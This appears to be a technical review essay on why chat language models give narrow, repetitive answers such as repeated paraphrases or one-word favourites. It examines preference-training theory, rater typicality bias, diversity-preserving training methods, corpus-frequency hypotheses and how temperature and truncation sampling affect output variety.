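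Sinha and colleagues conclude that the ratio between the two grows exponentially and that collapse is inevitable. This overstates the speed when rewards are exactly equal, because the growth slows as wrong answers disappear. Once every answer is correct, none scores above the average, so the reward no longer reinforces any of them. Their analysis also omits the KL penalty, which pulls the ratio back towards the reference model's. This pull is weak when β is very small, which may be why GX-Chen and colleagues' runs collapsed despite the penalty.

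### Raters prefer familiar text

The argument so far allows the reward gaps to favour any wording. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that the gaps systematically favour the wording that was already most likely. They attribute this to typicality bias, which is raters' tendency to prefer familiar text to equally good but less familiar text. The idea draws on psychological findings that people like things they have met before and judge easily processed text to be truer and better.

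They model the bias by adding a term to the reward:

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log ref(y)

Here r_true is the answer's real usefulness, and α is the strength of the bias. Substituting this into the optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β)

Among equally useful answers, the trained model raises the reference probabilities to a power greater than 1. If α is 0.4 and β is 0.1, the power is 5. Two paraphrases that start at 60 and 40 per cent end up at 88 and 12 per cent. This sharpening has the same effect as sampling from the reference model at a temperature of 0.2, but it is built into the trained model's weights.

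The main evidence comes from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. *Verbalized Sampling* compares 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. Raters tended to give the higher helpfulness rating to the answer that was more likely under a base model. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. An answer's chance of being rated more helpful was 17 to 19 percentage points higher when the difference in likelihood was one standard deviation above average than when it was one below.

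This is good evidence that likelihood and ratings are linked, but it does not fully separate the effect of familiarity from that of clarity. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear writing may well be more predictable. In a second test, five base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability in 52 to 62 per cent of pairs, depending on the model and the dataset. This result also has more than one possible explanation, since raters may prefer familiar text or better answers may be somewhat more likely. In one of the four datasets, the ratings came from GPT-4 rather than people.

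The estimate also doesn't match the formula, because Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. With α at 0.57 and β at 0.1, the formula as written gives a power of 6.7, which turns a 60–40 split into 94–6. If the bias depends on the average per token, as in the estimate, the power for a twelve-token paraphrase is only about 1.5, and the split becomes 65–35. For a 200-token answer, the power would be about 1.03. The bias may therefore be real but explain only a modest part of the collapse.

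Typicality bias in preference data also cannot explain narrowing that occurs before preference training starts. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) took two families of 7-billion-parameter models and measured how predictable each family's stories were to the other family's base model. After SFT, the stories were 9 per cent less surprising per token in one family and 25 per cent less in the other. Preference training with DPO did not make them any less surprising.

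They also tested whether post-training makes models prefer predictable writing when they act as judges. Developers increasingly use models to supply preferences, so a judge that shared the writer's habits could reinforce them in the next round of training. Each judge compared 200 pairs of stories written by the other model family. No trained judge's estimated preference for the more predictable story rose by even one percentage point, although the data can't rule out a rise of about five points on the pairs that differed most. The result is somewhat reassuring, but the test covered only ten prompts and two small model families.

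### Scoring answers one at a time

A more basic cause of repetition is that each reward depends only on the prompt and one answer, so the tenth copy of an answer scores as high as the first. Suppose four paraphrases of the airline sentence score 0.80, 0.79, 0.79 and 0.78. Ten copies of the first total 8.0, while ten answers chosen evenly from the four total 7.9 on average. Without a KL penalty, the optimal model always gives the top-scoring answer. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* calls this distribution collapse and describes it as a flaw in the standard objective.

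One reasonable defence of this design is that someone who asks a question once wants the best available answer, not a random draw from the plausible ones. If a model estimates that a statement is 80 per cent likely to be true, it should reply "probably" every time. Replying "yes" 80 per cent of the time and "no" otherwise would add variety but be much less useful. Base models need a low temperature to give reliable answers, and post-training removes that need.

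Concentrating on one answer is easiest to defend when that answer is clearly better than the others. When four paraphrases are about equally good, concentrating on one instead of picking among them at random barely helps a person who asks once, and it gives less variety to someone who needs forty. It also makes people's texts more alike when many of them send similar requests.

Evaluation can further reduce variety, because developers who choose β by asking raters to judge single answers have no reason to preserve it. If raters instead judged sets of three answers from each model, they would probably prefer a model trained with a larger β, at least for tasks such as suggesting story ideas.

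### Fine-tuning methods that keep more variety

One approach is to change the SFT loss. Focal loss multiplies the loss on each token by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the model gives that token, so tokens the model already predicts well count for less. With γ at 2, a token given 90 per cent probability has a weight of 0.01, compared with 0.25 for one given 50 per cent. GEM instead fits a sharpened copy of the model's probabilities to the data, which leaves the actual probabilities flatter. If the sharpening squares the probabilities, for instance, the copy can reach 95 per cent on a token while the model stays at 81 per cent.

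Klypa and Cherednichenko combined the two in a loss they call TOFU. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on short prompts, where a model judge rated quality from 0 to 5:

| Training | Self-BLEU (lower means more varied) | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 12.2 | 3.5 |
| Cross-entropy | 44.5 | 4.2 |
| Focal loss | 28.3 | 4.1 |
| GEM | 25.9 | 4.1 |
| TOFU | 20.9 | 4.0 |
| λ-PR (another alternative loss) | 2.8 | 2.1 |

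TOFU removed nearly three quarters of the extra overlap with little loss of quality. λ-PR shows that a model can easily become more varied by writing badly. In mathematics, TOFU mainly made the model's attempts more varied. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one benchmark, the share of problems solved at least once rose from 31 to 39 per cent, while the average success rate stayed near 15 per cent.

In theory, GEM has the same optimum as ordinary fine-tuning followed by sampling at a higher temperature. Klypa and Cherednichenko reply that real training stops well before the optimum, so the resulting models differ.

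Chen, Liu and Meng (2026), in *SED-SFT*, add a term that rewards entropy only at selected tokens, so that the model isn't pushed to vary where only one token makes sense. After reinforcement learning, their models scored 1.2 and 2.1 points higher on average across eight mathematics benchmarks than models fine-tuned with cross-entropy.

Annotation-anchored training also changes pretraining. Developers label each pretraining passage with short tags for its topic, setting, people and so on, and the model learns to predict both the tags and the text. During fine-tuning, each example answer also has tags, but they don't count towards the loss. The model therefore learns to write a good answer given the tags, while its distribution over tags stays close to the one from pretraining. When someone sends a request, the model first samples tags and then writes an answer that fits them.

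In the largest model tested, with 2.5 billion parameters, the entropy of story attributes was 8.56 before fine-tuning, 6.88 after ordinary SFT and 8.30 with the new method. The new method therefore recovered about 85 per cent of the entropy lost in ordinary SFT, without reducing accuracy on school mathematics. The smaller models recovered less, about 73 per cent with 0.6 billion parameters and 56 per cent with 1 billion. Developers also can't simply add the method to an existing model. Without the tags in pretraining, the 1-billion-parameter model recovered only about a quarter of the lost entropy.

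These tags would help little with paraphrasing, because the original sentence already fixes the topic, the people and the place. The tags would have to describe form instead, such as which clause comes first, whether the verb is active, or how formal the sentence is. That seems feasible, since the researchers recommend tags for whatever the prompt leaves open.

### Preference methods that keep more variety

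GX-Chen and colleagues use the ratio formula to design a reward with a varied optimum. Their method, MARA, sets a threshold for a good answer and picks as an anchor z the good answer that the reference model considers most likely. Every good answer y then receives the reward

r(z) + β × (log ref(z) − log ref(y))

This bonus for unlikely answers exactly cancels the differences in probability that come from the reference model, so all good answers are equally probable at the optimum. In the experiment with the numbers 1 and 2, the model learned in many runs to produce both about equally often.

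They also trained Qwen3-1.7B on real user requests and tested it on creative questions. The average number of functionally different answers was 4.0 before training, 3.9 to 4.0 after two standard methods, and 4.1 or 4.6 with the two versions of MARA. MARA also raised variation in word sequences from 0.41 to as much as 0.57, compared with about 0.5 for the standard methods. Semantic diversity did not improve, but more varied wording without more varied meaning would suit paraphrasing. However, if an automatic check scores an output that changes the meaning above the threshold, MARA may give it an especially large bonus because it is unusual.

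Sinha and colleagues instead divide each answer's reward by its share of the current batch. If 12 of 16 sampled answers are the same paraphrase and each answer is worth 1 point, each copy earns 1.33 points and a paraphrase that appears once earns 16, so every distinct wording earns the same total. On a grid with four equally good targets, standard training settled on one, while the corrected version found all four. But with paraphrases, a changed comma would count as a distinct wording, so the method would need a better rule for deciding when two sentences are the same.

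Other methods change which answers the model learns to prefer. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) selects varied answers from those that score above a threshold. *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (2024) compares groups of answers, which addresses the weakness of scoring them one at a time. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists further variants, including one that gives unusual answers more weight and one that rewards novelty and surprise alongside usefulness. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) continues pretraining on creative writing, then uses reinforcement learning to encourage varied stories.

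Using a model judge to reward novelty would be risky. When Nik Khah and Bahreini asked model judges which of two texts was "more creative", none of the trained judges reliably preferred a story to the same words in random order. One chose the scrambled version 87 per cent of the time. All of them reliably preferred the story when asked which text was better.

Even a reliable reward restores only the kind of variety it measures. Stories kept the same emotional arcs and openings despite diversity-preserving training. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* tentatively attributes this to training that exploits and amplifies hidden preferences in the reward, even while surface measures of diversity look good. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) similarly criticises earlier work for measuring repeated words and embedding distances without saying which properties of a story should vary.

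## Does the frequency of text in the training corpus explain it?

One simple explanation is that a model repeats whatever its training text contains most often, and post-training only brings this preference out. But "most often" could refer to words, to whole answers or to a kind of text. These possibilities lead to four hypotheses with different predictions:

- Models favour common words. A word's overall frequency should then predict which answer wins, however someone phrases the request.
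- A particular answer often follows a particular request in the corpus. The favourite should then change with the phrasing, and base models should already rank it highly.
- Text that looks like a task, such as an exercise with an answer key, usually shows one conventional answer. Prompts in that style should then narrow the answers even if the corpus never contained the same request.
- Earlier assistants' answers reach later models through web pages or training data. Models that share such data should then share unusual favourites, including ones that people rarely choose.

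Several of these could be true at once. None of them explains concentration by itself, because a model that reproduced its corpus exactly would also reproduce the corpus's variety. A favourite can reach 95 per cent only if the relevant part of the corpus is that one-sided or training sharpens the preference.

### One-word answers from 105 models

The most detailed evidence comes from one-word answers, where exact repeats are easy to count. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) sent each of 96 prompts eight times to each of 105 models from more than twenty developers, at a requested temperature of 1. Most prompts named a category, as in "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." One just asked for a word. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 to recent releases such as GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and gave 78,348 valid answers.

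In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer accounted for at least 80 per cent of all replies. "Oak" made up 95 per cent of the answers for trees, "hammer" 95 per cent for tools and "carrot" 92 per cent for vegetables. The top answer's share was 58 per cent in the median category and only 23 per cent for virtues, where "honesty" led. When the models could pick any word, 372 of 816 answers were "serendipity", followed by "apple" with 44.

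The one-word limit does not explain this, since "oak" still led with 95 per cent when models could write more. Names were an exception. Picasso was the top painter in one-word replies, but Vincent van Gogh led in longer ones. Small models do not explain it either, since answers from the 87 models from major developers were slightly more concentrated than those from the full set.

A pooled share combines two things: how often each model repeats itself and how far different models agree. To measure agreement, Parikh scored each answer a by how surprising it was given the other models' answers:

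s(a) = −log₂ [(n(a) + 1) / (N + V)]

Here n(a) is the number of times other models gave that answer, N is the total number of their answers, and V is the number of distinct answers. An answer that makes up half of the other models' answers scores about 1 bit. If the other models gave 830 answers and there were 20 distinct ones, an answer that no other model gave would score 9.7 bits.

Average scores ranged from 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Phi-4, a small open model. Models that developers or hobbyists had tuned to play a persona averaged 2.50, and those from the leading American labs averaged 1.54. A high score does not always mean that a model's own answers vary. Claude Fable 5 named gouda as a cheese and mango as a fruit all eight times, while most other models gave different answers.

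GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen moved towards the common answers over successive releases, but several models in the fifth Claude generation moved away from them. Reasoning before answering usually made the choice more conventional. Among 25 models that let users switch reasoning off, the average score was 1.54 with default settings and 2.10 without reasoning.

When models did not give the top answer, they often gave the same alternative. Mustard made up 91 per cent of the condiment answers other than ketchup, and Tesla made up 95 per cent of the inventor answers other than Edison.

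### Common words are often not the favourites

Parikh then checked the answers against a list of word frequencies from several large collections of text. In only 14 of 96 categories, the models' top answer was also the answer most frequent in text. "Potato" is about three times as frequent as "carrot", yet it made up only 4 of 828 vegetable answers. "Serendipity" ranked 113th in frequency among the 122 words that models picked freely. On average, the models gave their favourite answer 63 per cent of the time, whereas a model that chose among the same answers in proportion to their frequency in text would give it 12 per cent of the time.

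The word-frequency hypothesis fails even if we account for sharpening. Preference training or a low temperature can turn a small lead into a large one, but raising every word's frequency to the same power keeps the words in the same order, so "potato" would lead "carrot" by even more.

Frequency still has some influence. Within a category, more frequent words tended to be more common answers, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. Across categories, though, the top answer's frequency in text had almost no relation to its share of the answers.

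The test is imperfect because the frequency list combines all the meanings of a word. Parikh argues that this favours the frequency hypothesis, and it does when the winner has a second meaning, as "rose" does. But it can also count against the hypothesis. If even one model answers "date" when asked for a fruit, the calendar sense could make "date" the predicted winner. The figure of 14 categories may therefore be somewhat too low, but combined meanings can't explain cases like carrot and potato.

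The same mismatch appears in longer texts. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) reports that "delve" was more than four times as common in ChatGPT's writing as in scientific preprints, and at least 15 times as common as in Wikipedia. The model was therefore not reproducing the word's frequency in either source.

Frequency in the training corpus predicts a model's grammatical patterns better than its choice of words. In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) looked for part-of-speech sequences that recur across a model's outputs. For example, "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" have the same sequence. They listed the 50,000 most common six-word patterns in a sample of OLMo's pretraining corpus. About three quarters of the patterns that recurred in the chat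 model's text were on the list, compared with 35 per cent of those in human writing. OLMo had learned these patterns by its first saved checkpoint, long before post-training.

This is relevant to paraphrasing because a model may be more likely to produce a familiar construction than an unusual one. But it shows only that models rely on common patterns, not that they use the same pattern each time they paraphrase a particular sentence.

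### Models are narrower than people

Models may agree on "oak" partly because people do, but they agree more than people do. Parikh compared models' answers in 20 categories with those from a study in which American students listed examples of each, counting only each student's first example. The top answer averaged 36 per cent among the students and 69 per cent among the models, and the models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. Only 31 per cent of the students put oak first among trees. Orange was the first fruit for 14 per cent of them but made up 3 of 828 model answers.

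Countries were the clearest exception. Two thirds of the students named their own, the United States, while the models spread their answers over Japan, France, Canada and others.

Parikh also gave each model a single vote, for its most frequent answer, because eight answers from one model are not equivalent to answers from eight people. In the 14 categories with full human data, the spread of the models' votes was equivalent to 2.2 equally common answers, compared with 8.9 for the students. At least one student had given the answer that received the vote in 92 per cent of cases, so the models were mostly choosing from a small part of the human range.

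The students knew they could list several examples, and they were young Americans surveyed around 2004. A broader population would probably have given even more varied answers. It is harder to say whether first thoughts are the right comparison, because a model learns from written text. Children's books, vocabulary lists and quizzes may give oak as the example of a tree far more consistently than students do. If so, the models could match their training text and still vary less than the students.

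### The dispute over converging metaphors

One-word answers also avoid a dispute about earlier evidence that different models converge. In *Artificial Hivemind*, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and the paper describes the results as two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. More generally, the paper treats similar sentence embeddings as evidence of convergence, using similarity thresholds no higher than 0.8.

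*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) objects that two answers to the same prompt will resemble each other even if their ideas differ, because they share a topic and a style. The original comparison was with answers to unrelated prompts, whose median similarity is about 0.11. When two answers to the same prompt expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, the median was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 per cent of these pairs were above 0.8.

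Accounting for this objection reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. In the original data, 61 per cent of same-prompt pairs had a similarity above 0.8, two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas. The remaining difference could come from repeated ideas, though nobody knows how similar people's answers to these prompts would be.

Schaeffer and colleagues also had a language model label what each metaphor compared time to, in 2,150 answers from 43 of the models in the original study. A river appeared in 90 per cent of the answers, weaving in 3 per cent, and dozens of other images occasionally. The description of two clusters was therefore wrong, and it understated how much one image dominated.

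Time was also a favourable choice of topic, since answers about it were among the least varied across the twelve topics tested with newer models. The comparison with a river goes back at least to Heraclitus, and people might use it nearly as often as models do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

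### How phrasing changes the favourite

Word frequencies in the training corpus don't change when a request is reworded, so they cannot explain why rewording it changes the answer. When asked to name a gemstone, the models in Parikh's study divided their answers mainly among diamond (30 per cent), sapphire, ruby and emerald. When asked for "a precious stone", they answered diamond 88 per cent of the time. Only 44 of the models received the second wording, but the wording probably caused a change that large. When the same 44 were asked for an unusual fruit, two uncommon words, durian and rambutan, made up 78 per cent of the answers.

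This fits the hypothesis that particular answers tend to follow particular requests in the corpus. "Precious stone" may appear near "diamond" more often than "gemstone" does. This remains a guess because nobody has checked the corpora.

Base models already prefer many of the same answers. For each category, Parikh took about six of the most common answers and compared the probabilities that base models gave them after a plain question. The base models ranked the overall favourite first in 56 to 68 per cent of categories, compared with 17 per cent by chance. SFT did not raise this share, but it made models actually give the favourite far more often. The table shows how often each version gave the overall favourite, with the entropy of its answers in brackets:

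| Model | Base | After SFT | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 23% (3.19 bits) | 54% (1.35) | 58% (1.15) | 57% (1.09) |
| Olmo 3 7B | 25% (3.04) | 37% (1.87) | 43% (1.49) | 42% (1.43) |
| Tülu 3 8B | 5% (3.92) | 22% (2.93) | 19% (2.88) | 18% (3.00) |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 15% (3.41) | – | – | 40% (2.04) |

For Olmo 3.1 32B, SFT reduced the effective number of answers from about nine to two and a half. Some of that drop occurred only because the model learned to answer. The ranking test avoids this problem and indicates that many of the favourites existed before SFT. Their origin is less certain because the base versions of Olmo 3 had already seen some instruction data.

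The task-format hypothesis goes further, predicting that a prompt can narrow the answers just by looking like an exercise. In a useful test by Fortier and colleagues, a prompt listed three metaphors and then asked for one about time. When the three examples were familiar, 82 per cent of the new metaphors used a river and 17 per cent a thief. With less conventional examples, such as comparisons to a library or a kettle, the river's share fell to 27 per cent, and most of the other metaphors were spread over 26 different images. When just one of the examples was familiar, the river's share was 64 per cent.

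The list format was the same in each case, so looking like an exercise was not enough to produce the narrowest results. The results depended on how conventional the examples were. This still supports a version of the hypothesis in which a model infers from the prompt what kind of text it is continuing. If ordinary paraphrase requests resemble schoolbook exercises, the model may respond with answers typical of schoolbooks.

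Shaib and colleagues found weaker evidence for the same idea. OLMo's chat model used at least one recurring sentence pattern in 99 per cent of the textbook passages, stories and blog posts it was instructed to write, and in 83 per cent of its continuations of passages from its pretraining corpus. The difference per word was much smaller, so text length may explain part of the gap.

### How many answers the training text shows

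The task-format hypothesis also assumes that training text rarely contains several good answers to the same request. Paraphrase datasets mostly fit this assumption. Microsoft's corpus of news paraphrases and Quora's collection of duplicate questions consist of sentence pairs, so they usually have one rewording of each sentence, although some questions occur in several pairs. MS-COCO has five captions per picture, which researchers often use as paraphrases, but the captions are independent descriptions and may mention different details. Instruction sets such as Alpaca usually have one answer per request.

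A dataset can have many more paraphrases per sentence. In the crowdsourcing study that researchers later repeated with ChatGPT, workers wrote about 200 for each starting sentence. But the number of references per sentence is not enough to show how varied a dataset is, because a model can also learn variety from sentences that have only one reference each.

The scarcity of repeated answers also makes it hard to compare a model's variety with that of its corpus. Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, get around this by pooling many different inputs. They measure how varied the combinations of input and output are, then subtract the variety of the inputs:

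H(output | input) = H(input, output) − H(input)

Both terms are calculated from embeddings, so similar texts count as partly the same. The experiments took openings of three to five tokens from the training corpora of three base model families and compared the original continuations with the models' own.

Every model's output was less varied than its training corpus. On a scale where higher numbers mean more distinguishable outputs, OLMo's training text scored 339, while the model's continuations scored 297 with ordinary sampling and 219 with greedy decoding. The shortfall with ordinary sampling was 12 per cent for OLMo and about 8 per cent for both Pythia and GPT-Neo. It was smaller when the models received longer openings. The gap was wider for wording, where the share of distinct two-word sequences was 0.56 in OLMo's output and 0.71 in the corpus.

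Base models therefore seem to lose some variety before instruction tuning. The loss looks modest next to the effect of SFT on one-word answers, although the two measures are too different to compare exactly. Exercises and answer keys could also be far less varied than the rest of a corpus, but the study averages over ordinary text, which would hide the difference.

### Favourites from earlier assistants

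A forum post, *What’s up with different LLMs generating near-identical answers?*, describes asking three models from competing companies for a funny joke. All three told the one about not trusting atoms because they make up everything. When each model then told five more, the only overlap was one joke that two of them shared.

The discussion offers several untested conjectures. Someone may have published a chat containing the joke, and later models may have learned it as the expected reply. Raters may all like the same safe jokes. Developers may also train on the same public datasets and on one another's outputs, which would explain why some models have claimed that OpenAI made them. One reply per model isn't enough to distinguish between these conjectures.

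Parikh tracked one favourite word, "serendipity", through the training of Olmo 3.1 32B. When asked to pick a word, the base version never chose it in 199 valid replies. After SFT it was the most common answer, at 14 per cent. Only 395 of the 2.15 million SFT examples contain the word, or about one in 5,400. In some of these examples, the model calls a simulated tool that returns random words, and the tool returned "serendipity" most often, 21 times.

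One system may thus have learned a word that another system often produces from a model-written example. However, the evidence is only a correlation, and preference training and reinforcement learning later reduced the word's share to 2 per cent. Olmo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B did not produce it at any stage in 50 attempts. Parikh suggests training the same base model with and without these examples, which would test the link directly.

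Two of the DeepSeek models in the study give a stronger reason to look beyond the pretraining corpus. V3-0324 and V3.2 descend from the same base model, but their most common answers differed in 40 of 96 categories. V3-0324 gave the same answer all eight times in 35 categories, while V3.2 did so in only 7. Some of the differences in the most common answer are probably due to chance, because eight samples from a varied model may not reveal the answer it gives most often, but later training must have caused most of the difference in repetition. Both models' training drew on model-written reasoning, so such data does not always make a model's answers less varied.

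Models from the same family also shared rare answers more often than their general tendency to avoid common ones would predict. For 56 of 93 models, the closest match was from the same family, compared with about 43 expected. Shared post-training data could explain this, but models in the same family often share pretraining data too.

Text written by models can be uniform. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) compared small models that wrote mathematics exercises for use in pretraining. Of 10,000 texts from a Qwen 3 model, 7,619 began with the label "Problem:". A similar set from SmolLM2 had 1,897 different openings, and it made better training data even though many of its solutions were incomplete. The exercises that share a label may still differ, but a model trained on a corpus full of such text would learn one standard way to begin. There is a similar concern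 about the fine-tuning data for Olmo 3 Think, which came from two teacher models.

Public chatbot logs can't be the original cause of mode collapse, because OpenAI's text-davinci-002 was already giving the same few answers repeatedly before ChatGPT was released. Those answers may still have come from earlier models whose outputs it was trained to imitate.

### The missing count

No published study appears to have counted paraphrase requests and their answers in an open pretraining corpus, then compared the counts with how varied a model's paraphrases are. Fortier and colleagues mention a preliminary analysis in which corpus frequency alone did not predict convergence, but they did not analyse the pretraining corpora directly.

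A controlled study of word frequencies shows how one might proceed. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, trained models from scratch on four corpora, changing the text but not the training recipe. For each benchmark, they measured how well its vocabulary matched the corpus:

UCE = −Σ Q(w) log P(w)

Q(w) is a word's share of the benchmark text and P(w) is its share of the corpus, so a lower value means a closer match. Corpora with lower values produced more accurate models on all ten benchmarks. Selecting documents from one corpus to improve the match raised accuracy on the target tasks by about 14 percentage points per bit. Word frequencies therefore affect what a base model gets right, but the experiments did not measure how varied its answers were.

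For paraphrasing, researchers could first search an open corpus for passages that ask for a rewording and supply one. Shaib and colleagues searched a sample of 10 billion tokens for sentence patterns, so a search of this size is feasible. Researchers could record how many rewordings each passage gives, which constructions they use and whether the page predates ChatGPT. They could then sample a few hundred paraphrases of similar sentences from a base model and its chat version, discard those that change the meaning, and calculate the entropy of the rest.

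A correlation between variety in the corpus and variety in a model's answers would not show that one causes the other, because a sentence with only one obvious paraphrase will have little variety in both. To test for causation, researchers could train three copies of a small model on paraphrases of the same 1,000 sentences. For each sentence, the first copy would train on a single paraphrase repeated eight times, the second on eight different paraphrases by people, and the third on eight samples from a chat model. All three would then go through the same post-training, and researchers would compare their paraphrases of new sentences before and after it. Differences in variety before post-training would show that the corpus has an effect. If those differences disappeared afterwards, the corpus would matter little for chat models.

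## What temperature and other decoding settings can change

Whatever causes a model to repeat the same paraphrase, most users can change only the prompt and how the software picks tokens. They usually start by raising the temperature. This can help when one token is slightly more likely than the alternatives, but it does almost nothing when that token is far more likely.

The software divides every token's score by the temperature T, so two tokens whose scores differ by Δ nats have odds of exp(Δ/T) to 1, regardless of the other tokens in the vocabulary. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 therefore reduces the odds to their square root.

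### When the preference is strong

If the top two tokens are 14 nats apart, a gap that has come up in experiments on prompting, the odds at temperature 1 are about 1.2 million to 1 in favour of the first. At temperature 2 they are still about 1,100 to 1, so a hundred calls would have only a 9 per cent chance of producing the second token at least once. A 70/30 split between the two would need a temperature of 14/ln(70/30), or nearly 17. At that temperature, a token 40 nats below the favourite would still be about a tenth as likely as the favourite, and with tens of thousands of such tokens the output would be noise.

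Two openings can be equally good even when their log probabilities differ this much. In Kim and No's test of first tokens, the token that Gemma's chat model ranked twentieth had a log probability about 15 nats below that of the top token, but led to correct answers just as often.

### When the preference is mild

Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 0.9, ten reasonable alternatives 0.01 each, and 100,000 unsuitable tokens one in a billion each. (The total is 1.0001, but the excess makes no difference here.) The last column of the table assumes that all twelve steps of a sentence have these probabilities.

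| Temperature | Top token | Ten alternatives together | Unsuitable tokens together | Sentences with no unsuitable token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 0.01% | 99.9% |
| 1.2 | 81% | 19% | 0.3% | 97% |
| 1.5 | 62% | 31% | 7% | 44% |
| 2 | 19% | 20% | 62% | 0.001% |
| 2, unsuitable tokens removed first | 49% | 51% | 0 | 100% |

Temperature 2 makes the top token less likely, but most of the probability goes to unsuitable tokens, because there are 100,000 of them, even though each is still 30,000 times less likely than the top one. If the software removes them before applying temperature 2, the suitable alternatives get about half of the probability, and the branching factor of the step rises from 1.7 to 6.5.

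The damage from a higher temperature also depends on the length of the output. At temperature 1.2, about 3 per cent of twelve-token sentences would contain an unsuitable token, compared with two thirds of 400-token answers. A short paraphrase can therefore be sampled at a higher temperature than a long chain of reasoning.

### How truncation makes a higher temperature usable

Top-p sampling is one form of truncation, which removes the least probable tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling, another form, keeps only the k most probable tokens. In *Turning Up the Heat*, Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) proposed min-p sampling, which keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's. If the fraction is 0.05 and the top token has a probability of 90 per cent, the cut-off is 4.5 per cent.

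Truncation alone adds no variety, because it only removes tokens and redistributes their probability among the rest. It is useful for making a higher temperature safe, as in the last row of the table.

The order of the two operations can matter a great deal. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, explains that top-p and min-p depend on probabilities, which temperature changes, while top-k depends only on the ranking, which stays the same. This is what common settings do to the example at temperature 2:

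| Method | Truncation first | Temperature first |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 40 | Alternatives get 51%, junk 0.05% | The same |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | About half of the alternatives survive, with no junk | Junk still gets 60% |
| Min-p, fraction 0.05 | Only the top token survives | Alternatives get 51%, with no junk |

The same min-p setting can thus give plenty of variety or none, depending on whether temperature is applied before or after truncation. llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally, truncates first by default, whereas Nguyen and colleagues recommend applying temperature first. Even in that order, min-p with a fraction of 0.05 keeps only tokens within about 3T nats of the top one, where T is the temperature. In the strong case, a token 14 nats behind would therefore survive only above temperature 4.7.

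The example makes top-k look better than it is, because its unsuitable tokens are all extremely improbable. In real text, some steps have only one or two sensible continuations, but top-k still keeps 40 tokens. *Min-k Sampling* (2026) reports that when the temperature rose from 1 to 3, a judge model's preference for answers sampled with top-k or top-p fell below 10%, in some cases almost to zero.

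### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen and colleagues illustrate min-p with a sentence about rainbows that breaks off after "dispersion of". The model gives "light" a probability of 98.3 per cent. At temperature 3 this falls to 34.4 per cent, and much of the rest goes to words that make no sense there. Adding min-p leaves only "light" (80.9 per cent) and "sunlight" (19.1 per cent), the kind of substitution someone looking for paraphrases would want.

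Their benchmark results also favour min-p at high temperatures. At temperature 1.5, Mistral 7B solved 18 per cent of the GSM8K problems with min-p and less than 1 per cent with top-p. At 0.7 it solved 35 per cent with min-p and 36 per cent with top-p, so min-p reduced the loss of accuracy at the higher temperature but did not prevent it. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, min-p kept accuracy at 25 per cent at temperature 3, which is no better than guessing.

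Nguyen and colleagues also had people rate sets of three stories, and concluded that min-p consistently beat top-p in both quality and diversity. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reanalysed the ratings and disagreed. The original analysis had left out the scores for plain sampling, a third of the data. It had also pooled all the settings, including one with top-p at 0.1, which is close to greedy decoding and so scored badly for diversity. In the settings meant to produce diverse text, min-p was significantly better in only one of twelve comparisons after Schaeffer and colleagues corrected for the number of tests. They also tested a range of models on GSM8K, and found that the samplers performed about equally well when each was tuned over the same number of settings.

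Nguyen and colleagues then ran a second human study, which they say reinforced their findings. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, min-p did better in that study mainly at high temperatures, where the stories were worse and less varied than at lower temperatures.

La Rosa's experiments explain much of the disagreement. He tested thirteen open chat models on questions with one correct answer. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.3 lowered six models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by 17 to 38 percentage points, mostly because their answers ran on to the length limit or never reached a conclusion. The other seven lost at most 10 points. Two models built on the same base lost 19 and 38 points, so post-training affected the size of the loss.

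For models that kept their accuracy, no truncation method clearly beat plain sampling at temperature 0.7 or 1.0. For the fragile models La Rosa tested, every method helped at 1.3, and the best one brought accuracy back to within six points of its level at 0.7. Min-p therefore does what it was designed to do, but the other methods do too, and they all help only at temperatures that most people never use. La Rosa did not measure diversity, so his results show when a higher temperature is safe but not how much variety it brings.

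### How much variety a higher temperature brings

For chat models, the measured gains in diversity from raising the temperature are mostly small. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) sorted 990 ideas from GPT-4o into categories. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 increased the number of categories from 22 to 23 and combinations of categories from 89 to 97. At 2.0 the text was often too garbled to classify. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, the ordinary chat version of Llama 3.1 8B wrote less varied stories at temperature 1.2 than a version trained for diversity did at 0.8.

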